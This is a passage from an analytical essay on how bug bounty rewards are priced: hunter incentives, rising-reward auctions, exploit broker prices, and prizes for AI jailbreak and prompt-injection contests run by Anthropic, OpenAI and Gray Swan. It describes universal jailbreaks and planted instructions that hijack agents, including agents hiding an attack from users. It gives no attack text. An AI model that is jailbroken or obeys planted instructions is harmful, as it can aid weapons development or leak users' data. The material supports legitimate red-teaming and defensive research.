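Maillart and colleagues also calculate how far the rise in rewards falls short of making up for this. They look at a single hunter in a single programme, with *k* as the number of bugs that the hunter has found. The hunter's total reward grows roughly as *k*^1.40, while the chance of reaching that number falls as *k*^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives

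expected payoff ∝ *k*^1.40 × *k*^−1.85 = *k*^−0.45

By the tenth bug, the total reward is about 25 times what it was at the first, but the chance of getting there is about 1 in 70, so the expected payoff has fallen to roughly 35% of its starting value. Assuming the same chance, the total reward would have had to grow about 70-fold, rather than 25-fold, to keep the expected payoff level.

Hunters can do better by moving between programmes. When Maillart and colleagues repeat the calculation across all 35 programmes together, the expected payoff rises slowly, as *k*^0.19. They also point out that a higher reward would have no effect on someone who has already found everything they can.

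The two studies differ on how much programmes compete. In the simplest of Maillart and colleagues' models, each new programme launched in a month is associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng, using a larger dataset that includes private programmes, find no statistically significant effect. It's therefore hard to say how much of the increase at Google was diverted from other companies.

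### Money, reputation and rivals

Sridhar and Ng interpret the low elasticity as a sign that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money. But *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* found that money and learning were the most important benefits to hunters, while reputation was one of the least important. For that study, 56 hunters listed what mattered to them, 159 rated the resulting 54 factors and 24 gave interviews. Scope, meaning which systems hunters are allowed to attack, most distinguished one programme from another. A broad scope raises the chance of finding a bug, so under the entry condition a company can make a search more attractive without raising the reward.

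These are self-reports, and the sample probably leans towards regular hunters. Most of the 159 respondents seem to have come from the 586 people the researchers contacted because they'd had a public bug report in the first half of 2020. Someone who found a single bug by chance and never came back was less likely to be among them.

Elasticity can be low even when hunters care a great deal about money. A hunter motivated only by money still won't find more bugs for a higher reward if they have no spare hours or have already found every bug they can.

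The model by Gal-Or and colleagues shows how reputation could lower the elasticity. A skilled hacker's effort in it is proportional to *R* + *r*, bounty plus reputation. The elasticity of effort with respect to the bounty is therefore

*R* / (*R* + *r*)

If reputation is worth nothing to hunters, the elasticity is 1. If it's worth four times the bounty, the elasticity is 0.2, which is about what the HackerOne data show. But reputation can be the main explanation only if hunters value it that highly, and in the survey they ranked it near the bottom.

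The formula never gives an elasticity above 1, so it can't explain the response in tier 0 by itself. Other parts of the model come closer. Experts stop looking for minor flaws altogether once severe ones offer a better return for the effort, so a higher reward can redirect much of a person's work at once. This resembles what the veterans did at Google. In an extension where people choose whether to take part, a higher bounty also attracts more skilled hackers, which resembles what happened with the newcomers. The model fits incidental researchers less well. Its less skilled hackers get no reputation from minor flaws, so their effort rises in full proportion to the bounty, whereas incidental researchers seem to respond very little.

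When more hunters join a search, the total work grows more slowly than the number of hunters, because each hunter tries less hard. Suppose ten hunters and five criminals are looking for the same flaw. If ten more hunters join, the number of searchers rises from 15 to 25, and in the model each hunter's effort drops by 40%. Twice as many hunters at 60% of the effort do 20% more work in total.

This may be too pessimistic, since different people notice different things. Maillart and colleagues find that the number of bugs in a programme grows slightly faster than the number of hunters, with about 2.1 times as many bugs for twice as many hunters. Part of this correlation may exist because programmes with plenty of bugs attract more hunters.

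The pandemic let economists study what happens when many more people start searching. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues compare activity on Bugcrowd from March to May in each year from 2017 to 2021. The number of active hunters rose sharply in 2020, when many people had lost their jobs or been put on leave, while the number of programmes grew only a little faster than before. Hunters sent in far more valid reports, but most of the additional ones were duplicates.

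The share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36–37% in 2019 to 16% in 2020, then recovered by 2021. The 2020 fall alone was enough to cut the average payment for a valid report by 55%. More people were competing for the same rewards, so the lower average does not mean that bugs had become half as hard to find.

### Why the old reward was a poor guide to difficulty

The tier 0 bugs that hunters found at Google in late 2024 were no easier to find after the company changed its reward table. Some had probably been there for a long time, although the paper has no data on how many bugs existed in any given month. Suppose one of them took 100 hours to find, for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, so the search costs $10,000. If success is certain, the search is worth starting for the money at the new average payment of $16,626, but not at the old average of $7,417.

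An outsider who estimated difficulty by dividing the average payment by $100 an hour would have gotten 74 hours in June and 166 hours in July for this same bug. The old reward showed what Google was willing to pay, which was less than the search cost.

The small number of early reports was misleading too. Hunters found only six tier 0 bugs in eighteen months, then twenty in the next six. From the first count, it would have been reasonable to conclude that Google's most sensitive systems had very few bugs left, or that the remaining ones were extremely hard to find. But too few people had been looking in the right places, or they hadn't been looking for long enough, probably at least partly because of the pay.

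*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* reports that tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, and suggests that they may have become harder to find after hunters had found so many in late 2024. If so, raising rewards partly cleared a backlog that had built up while they were low, and results from the first six months exaggerate the long-run effect of the higher rewards. But other companies had also raised their rewards by 2025, which may have drawn some hunters away.

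Researchers can also estimate difficulty without using prices. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, look at how often a second person independently finds a reported bug. If many people are searching and hardly anyone else finds a particular bug, it's probably hard to find.

Atefi and colleagues apply this to Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. They conclude that bugs were harder to find in the stable versions that the public uses than in development versions, even though hunters rediscovered 8.6% of bugs in stable versions and 4.3% in development versions. Many more outsiders had reported bugs in stable versions, 1,297 compared with 198. They also had more time, since a bug took 81 days to fix on average in a stable version and 12 in a development version. The rediscovery rate in stable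 versions was therefore only twice as high with more than six times as many people and more than six times as long to search.

A rediscovery rate is based only on people who reported a find, so it leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing. A higher reward would also affect the rate by drawing in more searchers, so the rate is informative only alongside an estimate of how many people were looking.

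## Finding the price by raising it until someone accepts

A company that wants to know what a flaw costs to find can start with a low reward, raise it on a published schedule and record the sum at which someone first reports a flaw. Under the right conditions, this sum measures in money how hard the flaw was to find, which a reward from an ordinary table doesn't do because the company chooses it before anyone has searched.

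### Schechter's cost to break

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed the idea as a way to measure how secure a piece of software is. He wanted to find the cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in the system. This reflects how hard the task is for whoever can do it most cheaply, and it includes the work of turning the flaw into an attack. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) credits his thesis with the name "market price of vulnerability".

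Schechter hoped that companies would compete on this measure. Suppose a company offers $100 for a flaw in a rival's product, and someone sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same flaw for $100, so the rival's cost to break is at most $100. For its own product, the company offers $250 for every flaw, fixes each one and waits until the reports stop. It can then claim a cost to break of at least $250. A trusted third party buys the rival's flaw and keeps the details secret, because otherwise the rival could simply fix it. (This also leaves the rival's customers exposed.)

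A fixed reward is an expensive way to get such a figure. Suppose a product has 40 flaws, and the cheapest costs $500 to find, the next $1,000, and so on in $500 steps up to $20,000. A company that offers $20,000 from the start pays $800,000 for all 40. Raising the reward gradually and paying only what each flaw costs to find brings the total to $410,000. Schechter therefore suggested raising the reward over time and using the prices paid for the latest finds as the estimate.

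### One flaw and three searchers

Suppose a company offers $1,000 for a particular flaw and raises the offer by $100 a day. Three people could find it. Ana would need 100 hours and her time is worth $30 an hour, so her cost is $3,000. Ben would need 50 hours at $100 an hour, or $5,000. Carla would need 60 hours at $150 an hour, or $9,000. For simplicity, assume each person knows their own cost in advance, is sure to succeed, and reports the flaw on the day they decide to take part.

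The reward reaches $3,000 on day 20. If Ana reports then, the closing price equals the cost to break. But she would only break even, so she has a reason to wait. Ben would report on day 40, at $5,000, so the latest she can safely report is day 39, for $4,900. As Schechter points out, the searcher with the lowest cost can't hold out for more than the next searcher's cost. The closing price therefore falls between the lowest cost and the second-lowest.

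Converting the accepted reward from dollars into hours is risky. Even if the reward closed at exactly $3,000, dividing by $100 an hour would give 30 hours, and none of the three could find the flaw that fast. Ana wins because her hourly rate is low, although Ben would need only half as many hours.

In reality, Ana wouldn't know Ben's cost, and she would have to weigh a higher reward against the risk of losing it. Let *π* be her profit if she reports today, *g* the daily rise in the reward and *q* the chance that someone else reports the flaw before tomorrow. Waiting one more day pays if

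(1 − *q*)(*π* + *g*) > *π*, or equivalently *π* < *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If she thinks *q* is 10%, she waits until her profit reaches $900 and reports at $3,900. If she thinks it is 5%, she reports at $4,900. A slower schedule gives a more accurate price. If the reward rose by only $20 a day and *q* were still 10%, she would report at $3,180, but on day 109 instead of day 29.

The result changes if Ana has already found the flaw, perhaps while working on something else. She can't recover the $3,000 she spent, so the whole reward now counts as profit. At a *q* of 10% she reports immediately and accepts $1,000, a third of what the search cost her. A low closing price can therefore mean that someone had already found a flaw. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, notes that ordinary users sometimes discover flaws by chance, at no cost.

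Competition may also be much weaker than in these examples. Atefi and colleagues' figures for stable versions of Chromium imply a rediscovery rate of roughly 0.1% a day. At that rate, someone who already had a flaw would hold out for almost $100,000. In Schechter's scheme, the company resets the reward to its starting level after any report, which gives people another reason to report quickly. But someone with a different flaw can wait for the reward to climb again.

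### Collusion and thin fields

Ozment replies to Schechter and treats the scheme as an auction. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts. Schechter's scheme is the reverse, with one buyer, many possible sellers and a price that rises until a seller accepts. Maillart and colleagues write the schedule as *R*(*t*) = *R*₀ + *εt*, where *R*₀ is the starting reward and *ε* is the rate of increase.

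Ozment prefers this format to sealed bids because a reward is always on offer. Someone who comes across a flaw on the black market can sell it to the company without waiting for the next round of bidding. The format also doesn't reveal how many people are taking part, which makes collusion harder.

In the example, Ana and Ben could agree to hold back until day 79, the day before Carla would come in, and share $8,900. If all three colluded, they could wait as long as the company kept raising the reward. Ozment's main defence is to keep the number of searchers secret. A group that doesn't know who else is looking can't be sure of controlling the price and can't easily identify a member who breaks the agreement.

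This secrecy makes the price harder for outsiders to interpret. If Ana never hears of the offer, Ben can wait for Carla and also collect $8,900. The same flaw could then close at very different prices:

| What happens | Closing price |
|---|---|
| Ana already has the flaw and fears losing the reward | $1,000 |
| Ana reports as soon as the reward covers her cost | $3,000 |
| Ana waits until the day before Ben would come in | $4,900 |
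| Ana and Ben collude until the day before Carla would come in | $8,900 |
| Ana never hears of the offer, and Ben waits for Carla | $8,900 |

Ozment sees a serious risk that too few testers will take part, because they must learn the product before they can test it and may then find nothing. He cites research that found adding a single bidder can help an auctioneer more than fine-tuning the rules. He therefore suggests a high starting reward for the first few rounds, public credit for testers who find flaws, and a commitment to run the auction for a minimum time or until it has paid out a minimum sum.

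These measures would probably attract more searchers, but some make the price less informative. If the company starts at $6,000, Ana and Ben both want to report on the first day, and the closing price shows only that finding the flaw cost someone no more than about $6,000. Public credit lowers the price a searcher will accept. If the credit is worth $1,000 to Ana, she breaks even at $2,000.

Learning costs also make it harder to compare one closing price with the next. Suppose Ana spends $2,000 getting to know the product and needs to recover all of it from her first reward. If each flaw then takes $3,000 of work to find, she needs $5,000 for the first and $3,000 for the second. The price could fall by $2,000 even though the remaining flaws are no easier to find.

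The company can also distort the record. Ozment describes how it could plant a bug and have an accomplice report it when the reward gets too high, which would reset the price. A trusted third party that holds the prize money makes this harder to hide, and the company's reputation suffers whenever someone appears to find a flaw.

Cost is probably a bigger obstacle. A company that advertises a security level of $20,000 has to pay at least that much for every new flaw. Ozment expects a flurry of reports after a product's release, when customers use it in ways testers never tried. Customers may also take the resulting patches as a sign that the product is insecure. Ozment thinks the case for an auction is clearer before release.

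### Böhme's alternatives

In *Vulnerability markets*, a 2005 conference talk, Böhme described the market for information about vulnerabilities as neither structured nor liquid, meaning that it had no standard goods and too few trades to establish a reliable price. He later compared four arrangements: bug bounties, brokers that buy flaws and share them with subscribers, tradeable contracts that pay out depending on whether someone finds a flaw, and insurance against attacks. Fryer and Simperl, in *Web Science Challenges in Researching Bug Bounties*, report that he concluded bounties were not the best option because they were weak on efficiency.

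Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, explain the tradeable contracts, which Böhme thought might work better. An exchange issues them in pairs. One contract pays a fixed sum if nobody finds a vulnerability in a program by a certain date, and the other pays if somebody does. Suppose each pays $100 and the second trades at $30. If we ignore interest and payment for risk, traders think there is about a 30% chance that somebody will find a vulnerability by that date.

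This price is available every day, even if nobody ever reports anything, and a software company could use the contracts to insure itself against a flaw being found. But the price estimates the probability that someone will find a flaw, which depends on how many people are looking as well as on how hard the flaw is to find. A 30% chance might mean that a thousand people are looking for a flaw that is very hard to find, or that three people are looking for one that is fairly easy. A rising reward measures the cost of finding a flaw more directly, provided enough people compete for it.

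### Rising rewards in practice

Bounty programmes usually raise their rewards at irregular intervals instead of on a published schedule. Bugcrowd advises companies to offer higher rewards for better-tested targets. Fryer and Simperl report that it recommended $100 to $1,500 per flaw, averaging $300, for companies new to bounties. Bugcrowd based this advice on three years of its own data but didn't publish its method, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the price reflected difficulty and how much reflected what other customers paid.

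If a company raises rewards without a schedule, hunters have less reason to delay reporting a flaw, because they don't know when the next increase is coming. But the company has to judge for itself when an increase is due.

Google's reward for breaking into a Chromebook, a laptop that runs ChromeOS, comes closer to Schechter's procedure. In February 2015, according to SecurityWeek, Google offered $50,000 to anyone who could take lasting control of a Chromebook in guest mode through a web page. In March 2016, Google's *Get Rich or Hack Tryin’* announced that no submission had succeeded and doubled the reward to $100,000. The offer was open all year, with no limit on the number of winners.

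An anonymous researcher known as Gzob Qq claimed the $100,000 that September and again a year later, according to Sophos News' *Chromebook exploit earns researcher second $100k bounty* (2017). The second attack was an exploit chain, which combines several vulnerabilities into one working attack. Google (2018) says the bugs spanned five components.

Nobody accepted $50,000 in thirteen months, and somebody accepted $100,000 within six months. This is weak evidence that the attack cost between those two sums to develop, because the researcher may have started work before the increase or heard of the offer only because of it. The software also changed over that period, so the flaws used in September 2016 may not have existed a year earlier. Even without these problems, doubling the reward in one step would leave a wide range of possible costs.

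The second claim of the reward is even harder to interpret. Someone who had already broken into a Chromebook presumably knew the system well and could do it again with less effort, yet the reward was the same. The same person winning twice suggests that there were few competitors, although that person might also have been much better than many rivals.

Google's earlier and later prices don't fit a steady search for the lowest sum that works. Google had paid George Hotz $150,000 for a set of ChromeOS flaws at a contest in 2014, before it set the standing reward at $50,000. After paying $100,000 twice, a company following Schechter would have gone back to a lower sum. Google instead raised the reward, and by March 2025 its *ChromeOS Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* listed $500,000 for the same feat. ChromeOS may have become much harder to attack, or Google may have become more worried about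 what a successful attack could do.

### What exploit brokers pay for

An exploit broker buys working attacks and resells them, usually to governments. Two early buyers of flaws, iDefense and TippingPoint, used them to protect their own customers and also told the affected software company. Anderson and Moore complain that neither published its prices. Later brokers published theirs. In September 2019, Zerodium posted a maximum price of $2.5 million for an attack that took over an Android phone without any action by the owner and survived a restart. In April 2024, a rival, Crowdfense, posted maximum prices of $5 million to $7 million for attacks on iPhones.

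The price depends on which side of the market has to compete. In Ozment's auction there is one buyer, so sellers compete and push the price down towards the cost of finding the flaw. If one seller offers an attack to several buyers, the buyers compete and push the price up towards what the attack is worth to them. Suppose Ana takes her $3,000 flaw to an ordinary auction, where three buyers value it at $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. The bidding stops at about $60,000, when the second-highest bidder drops out. That is at least twelve times what she could get for the same 100 hours of work in Ozment's auction, competing with Ben.

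In July 2007, a Swiss company tried to set up this kind of market with WabiSabiLabi, an auction site for zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Vaas (2007) reports in *Bug Brokers* that researchers liked the prospect of a fair market price but objected that the site wasn't open about who ran it.

Brokers' prices also depend on how many customers want an attack, how well it works and how long it is likely to last. Suppose five governments would each pay a broker $40,000 a month for an attack that works nine times in ten and should last a year before someone fixes the flaw. If they pay in proportion to its reliability, it brings in 5 × $40,000 × 12 × 0.9 = $2.16 million, the most the broker can afford to pay for it. If the expected lifetime is only six months, the maximum halves, although the attack took just as long to develop. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a guide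 based on a 2022 talk by the security researcher Mark Dowd, likewise treats an exploit that its owner can't maintain as an asset that steadily loses value.

Exclusivity matters because each additional user makes an attack more likely to be discovered, and discovery ends its usefulness. *Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) models the sale of one exploit to two kinds of buyer, "defenders" who want to fix the flaw and "offenders" who want to use it. The exploit soon becomes worthless to offenders once a defender has it, so offenders pay partly to keep it secret. Without exclusivity, an attack can be surprisingly cheap. Financial Cryptography reports a price of $4,000 for an exploit of a Windows flaw that caused widespread trouble in the winter of 2005–06. The hackers sold it to anyone who could pay, so $4,000 was the price of one copy and is little evidence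 of what the exploit cost to develop.

Difficulty still affects a broker's price. Few people will offer an attack that is hard to develop, and the price has to make the work worthwhile. A flaw that is hard to find is also likely to stay secret for longer. But demand alone can change the price. In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because it had received so many. This is good evidence that the old prices were more than enough to attract sellers. The exploits may still have been valuable to customers and hard to develop, since a broker's customers may need only a few that do the same job.

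### Why bounty organisers seldom match brokers

A software company often needs less work from the seller than a broker does. *What is the right price for a security vulnerability?* explains that the company can fix a flaw as soon as it hears about it, while an attacker may have to get past several more defences to use it. Suppose finding a flaw takes 100 hours and building a reliable attack takes another 900. A company that pays $20,000 for the flaw and a broker that pays $200,000 for the finished attack are both offering $200 an hour. For a full chain like the one on the Chromebook, the bounty hunter also has to do much of the extra work, so the difference in work explains less of the price gap.

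A bounty can also be easier to collect. Fryer and Simperl recount that the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a PowerPoint exploit in 2007, before bounties were common, but the flaw was discovered and patched before he could agree on a price. A seller also has to prove that an exploit works without giving it away. A bounty programme publishes its prices and rules in advance, and some hunters will accept less money in return. Some won't sell to a broker at any price because they object to how its customers might use the exploit.

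Trying to outbid brokers could get very expensive, since the higher price would apply to every qualifying report. Governments could also respond by raising their own offers, and they have far more money. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a model of the zero-day market and concludes that price alone doesn't control the market. In the model, defenders can reduce attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently by paying for better tools to find them than by raising bounties.

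The gap is larger in some markets than in others. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of one underground market, finds that exploits sold there at prices equal to or above those in legitimate markets. Brokers' multimillion-dollar offers are mostly for complete attacks on phones and other widely used products, so they are a poor basis for estimating the value of an ordinary website flaw or the hours needed to find one.

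## Setting prizes for jailbreak and red-teaming competitions

The buyer and seller of a software exploit can usually agree on whether it works and what it gives access to. A jailbreak changes only what an AI model will write or do, so a company that wants to buy one has to define success itself. It also has to decide who may try and on what terms. Its reward table for ordinary flaws is little help in setting the prize.

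### Why reward tables fit a model's behaviour poorly

Reward tables rank flaws by harm, and the harm from a jailbreak depends on what attackers could do without it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

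Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same result rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. A reward table based on this scale could therefore go out of date whenever another company released a better tool.

Such a table would also tend to underpay difficult discoveries. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores 0 for how easily an attacker could get it, while one that is already public scores the maximum. That is a reasonable way to measure danger, and Anthropic attaches no payments to the scale. But more effort can lower a technique's score on this scale, whereas CVSS ignores the effort of finding a flaw.

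An attack on a model may also work once and fail the next time, whereas a software flaw can usually be exploited every time under the same conditions. OpenAI (2026) pays for attacks that hijack an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) only if they work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 40% of the time therefore earns nothing, even though an attacker who tries it three times has about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent.

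Jailbreaks may not run out the way bugs do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in material that an agent would read. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of a slowdown. But in the software bounties that Maillart and colleagues studied, the chance of finding a bug fell steadily.

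A fixed price per success could therefore be very expensive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants in Gray Swan's agent contest of spring 2025 succeeded more than 62,000 times in a month. Paying $250 for each success, the lowest reward in GitHub's table, would have cost more than $15.5 million.

Companies mostly avoid this either by offering a large sum for something rare, such as a universal jailbreak, or by paying for common successes out of a fixed pool.

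### What counts as success

The number of people who beat a competition's safeguards can depend more on how success is defined than on the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge, held that February, to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 people who got past at least one question. Four got past all eight, and Anthropic judged that only one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

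Organisers choose the number of questions. Anthropic used ten in its 2024 bounty and eight in the public challenge. OpenAI used ten for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.5, and both times a single prompt had to work on every question, from a new chat, without triggering moderation. If a method has an independent 70% chance of getting past each question, it gets past all five 17% of the time but all ten only 3% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, since a method that works on one question is more likely to work on a similar one. OpenAI offered $25,000 for each of its two challenges.

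Organisers also have to decide which answers count as successes. In the February challenge, Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The company later found that an improved grader would have changed 0.26% of the grades. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyse, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A model then scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria that included whether it hid the attack from the user. To succeed, an attack had to score above 7, a threshold the organisers based on earlier contests. With the same prize pool, a higher threshold would have meant fewer successes and a larger payment for each.

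### Who may enter and what access they get

Most bounties for universal jailbreaks are private. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which announced the 2024 bounty, explains that the company began with invited researchers so it could give them timely feedback. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

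Secrecy makes a bounty less attractive. People in Anthropic's current programme may tell others that they take part, but need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. This restriction reduces *B*, the non-monetary benefit in the entry condition, because a hunter can't easily show the work to peers or employers. The organiser may have to offer more money as a result, but if secrecy leads fewer people to enter, each has a better chance of being first.

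Gray Swan's contests are open to adults in most countries. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. But attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. An organiser might therefore need to raise a prize to attract enough people, even if the task still takes a skilled person the same number of hours.

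Free access is worth money too. Anthropic gives people in its current programme free use of a model with the latest safeguards. Willison (2026) links to an account of a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his AI assistant by email. The 6,000 attempts cost him $500 in model use, or about eight cents each. At that rate, the 1.8 million attempts in the Gray Swan contest would have cost $150,000, nearly as much as the prize pool. (The cost per attempt varies a lot between models and tasks, so this is only a rough comparison.)

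A competition prize can also be for an easier task than a real attack, because contestants work under more favorable conditions. Anthropic points out that its automatic grader gave contestants immediate feedback in February 2025, while a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. The company also left the safeguards unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have responded to attacks as they came in. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could see the whole conversation before planting their instructions, which real attackers can rarely do.

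### Partial successes, multiple winners and a limit on the total

A prize for a universal jailbreak alone gives most people little reason to start, because they probably won't find one. Also paying for partial success can give them much more reason, without raising the top prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. Suppose someone has a 1% chance at the larger prize and a 5% chance at the smaller one. On average, the larger prize is worth $250 to them and the smaller one $500. If they value their time at $100 an hour, the two prizes together justify seven and a half hours of work, compared with two and a half for the larger prize alone.

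In its terms for GPT-5.5, OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize and kept only the smaller discretionary awards. Anthropic's sliding scale ties payment to harm, as a reward table does, because the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the model's harmful answers are.

Paying only the first winner limits the cost and encourages people to hurry. But anyone who thinks they are behind has reason to stop, and the organiser may learn about only one weakness. Anthropic now pays for each new universal jailbreak, so a second person with a different method can also earn the reward. However, the company can't know in advance how much it will pay in total.

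With a fixed pool, contestants bear this risk instead. Microsoft (2024) announced a $10,000 contest that paid $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the four best teams, regardless of how much they achieved. The company reserved the right to extend the contest if fewer than four teams had solved at least 10% of the levels. If it had underestimated the difficulty, it could therefore give teams more time without changing the prizes.

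Some organisers divide the pool by stated difficulty, as CrowdStrike did with its three acts. Pangea's *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* describes an earlier $10,000 contest with three "rooms" of increasing difficulty, worth $1,000, $2,000 and the remaining $7,000. CrowdStrike's prizes of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000 follow the same 1:2:7 ratio. Two different sets of tasks are unlikely to have exactly the same ratios of difficulty, so the split looks more like a convenient way to divide a pool with a large final prize than a measure of difficulty.

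### Anthropic's rewards from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each made several offers for universal jailbreaks, and the top reward has generally risen.

| Offer | Task | Top reward | Who could earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Ten questions | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 | First person to succeed |
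| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | First accepted applicant to succeed |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Five questions on biology | $25,000 | First accepted applicant to succeed |
| Anthropic, current programme | A set of questions on biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, for each new jailbreak |
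| OpenAI, July 2026 | A set of questions on biology | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

In the 2024 bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype of Anthropic's safeguards. (Anthropic counted people as active if they made at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times.) Nobody found a universal jailbreak. A single full prize of $15,000 would have come to at most $5 per hour of the group's work. Many participants presumably overestimated their chances, hoped for something besides money, or both.

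In its announcement, Anthropic says it focuses on universal jailbreaks because of the harm they could do in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, but it doesn't explain there why it chose $15,000.

The public challenge opened on February 3, 2025, without a prize. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight levels, each with one question, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through all eight until the sixth day, several days after Anthropic offered the prizes. The prizes may have attracted more skilled participants or more effort, but some of the work would have continued without them.

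The 339 people who passed at least one level put in about 3,700 hours. Counting everyone who tried, there were 13,960 people and more than 10,000 hours. (A later Anthropic summary mentions a bug bounty in which participants found one universal jailbreak, which seems to mean this challenge and not the 2024 bounty.)

The challenge differed from the 2024 bounty in more than the prize. The prototype tested in 2024 had refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. For the challenge, Anthropic used an updated system that refused far fewer. The challenge also used different questions and was open to anyone. The success in February therefore doesn't show that $20,000 was enough where $15,000 had been too little.

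Anthropic eventually paid $55,000 to the four people who got through all eight levels. The two advertised prizes account for $30,000, which leaves $25,000 for the other two winners, an average of $12,500 each. That average is more than the $10,000 advertised for being first through all the levels, even though neither of the two had qualified for any prize under the original terms.

The company explained that it made the extra payments "to recognize the effort needed to jailbreak our system". These payments have the clearest stated link to difficulty of any in the series. But like GitHub's bonuses for exceptional work, they came too late to influence anyone's decision to take part. The total of $55,000 averages about $15 an hour across the 339 more successful participants, and at most $5.50 an hour across all participants.

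In the next round, in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It again gave potential harm as the reason for the bounty, since it expected some future models to need stronger protection, but it didn't explain the amount. On May 22, after the round had ended, the company moved participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites, if the jailbreaks concerned biological weapons.

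Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000, more than twice the 2024 figure. The company warns that jailbreaks could have worse consequences as models become more capable, which may explain some of the increase, although it doesn't give this as a reason. Its safeguards have also changed. Anthropic reports that people testing a redesigned version made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak of the current system might therefore be both more harmful and harder to find than one in 2024, and either would justify a higher reward.

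### OpenAI's biology bounties and its Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's rewards have changed less regularly. The top reward stayed at $25,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although the number of questions halved. The GPT-5.5 bounty covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI was worried about much the same harm each time, help with biological weapons. Either the two tasks were about equally hard, or the company didn't adjust the reward for difficulty.

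On July 9, 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward and turned its temporary bounty into a permanent private programme. The programme covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 until July 27, and only GPT-5.6 after that. The questions and product for GPT-5.5 were the same as before, so until July 27 the same work paid twice as much.

A permanent programme can also make the same reward justify more work. A researcher who learns how OpenAI's safeguards behave can use that knowledge on the next model, whereas in a temporary bounty most of it may be wasted. OpenAI also let people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty continue without a new application. Both changes make the offer more attractive, as does the extra $25,000.

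The Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI opened in March 2026, works more like an ordinary bounty for software flaws. It covers attacks that hijack an agent and make it leak a user's data, ways around account limits, and leaks of OpenAI's confidential information. Reports of other harmful behaviour by an agent must show that the harm is plausible and material. OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside these categories if they lead directly to user harm and the company can take specific steps to fix them.

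OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, including those that only make a model swear or repeat what is easy to find with a search engine. It handles jailbreaks in areas such as biology through private bounties.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty offers much lower rewards than those for a universal jailbreak. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that the maximum is $7,500 and that the first two payments, made within days of the launch, averaged $500. At the time, OpenAI offered up to $100,000 in its separate bounty for conventional security flaws. Two payments are too few to show what the Safety Bug Bounty usually pays, and the first reports to a new programme may be the easiest.

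The July reward for a biology jailbreak is nearly seven times the maximum in the Safety Bug Bounty. Potential harm is at least as good an explanation for the gap as the difficulty of finding the jailbreak. A universal jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon, while a hijacked agent might expose one user's email.

### Shared pools and the payment per success

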